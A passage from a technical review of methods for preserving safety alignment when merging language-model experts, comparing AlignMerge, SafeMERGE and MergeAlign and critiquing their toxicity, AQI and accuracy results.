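On these figures, AlignMerge comes close to the safety-trained model on safety and to the experts on usefulness. Averaged over four other model families, it scored 0.75 on AQI, and 8.9% of its outputs were toxic. Removing either safety term raised toxicity considerably, so both seem to contribute.

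AQI is weaker evidence than the other two measures. It compares the distance between the model's internal activations for safe and unsafe examples with the spread within each group. Roy and colleagues prefer it to refusal rates because it doesn't depend on how answers are sampled. But a model can represent harmful and harmless requests differently and still answer both, so a high AQI doesn't guarantee refusals. AlignMerge's optimisation also penalises low AQI, so a high AQI afterwards is partly a check that the optimisation worked. The toxicity and judge scores are more independent, though neither directly measures how many harmful requests the merge fulfils.

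The experts, which the main results identify only by number, produced just six or seven more toxic outputs per hundred than the instruction-tuned model, so they are a much milder test than an uncensored expert would be. The benefit over simpler methods is also hard to judge, because Roy and colleagues ran the comparisons themselves and described at least one competitor inaccurately. SafeMERGE mixes the task layer with the safety layer, but their "SafeMerge" keeps only one of the two, so its result of 11.8% toxic outputs is not a test of SafeMERGE.

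AlignMerge also requires the most computation of these methods. A full Fisher matrix for a model with 8 billion parameters would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so any implementation must approximate it. Roy and colleagues suggest a lighter version, in which a developer uses an ordinary merging method, monitors AQI and movement in safety-relevant directions, and rejects merges that cross a limit.

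### Adding an alignment vector

MergeAlign, which Thakkar and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in 2025, is much simpler. It adds an alignment vector, the difference between an aligned model and its pre-trained ancestor, to a domain expert. In the earlier notation, it combines $A$ and $E$ on the pre-trained model, so adding the expert doesn't have to subtract any alignment. They tested it on medical and financial versions of Llama 3, not on deliberately uncensored models.

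The AlignMerge comparison reports 10.5% toxic outputs for MergeAlign, but this result is no clearer a replication than the one for SafeMERGE. Roy and colleagues credit the method to Hammoud and colleagues and describe it as fitting merging weights to synthetic safety data, which is the approach discussed at the start of this section.

The SafeMERGE experiments include a baseline closer to MergeAlign, which merges a fine-tuned model with the instruction-tuned model it started from, at a weight of 0.5. For Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on GSM8K, this cut harmful answers to DirectHarm from 28.3% to 13.5% and lowered accuracy by about one point. For Qwen2.5, harmful answers fell only from 22.1% to 17.7%, and accuracy dropped from 77.0% to 65.7%. These fine-tunes started from the aligned model, unlike an expert built on the pre-trained one, so the figures don't transfer directly to MergeAlign. They suggest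 that adding alignment back throughout the model can substantially reduce some models' skill, and that the result can be no safer than the aligned model that supplies the vector.
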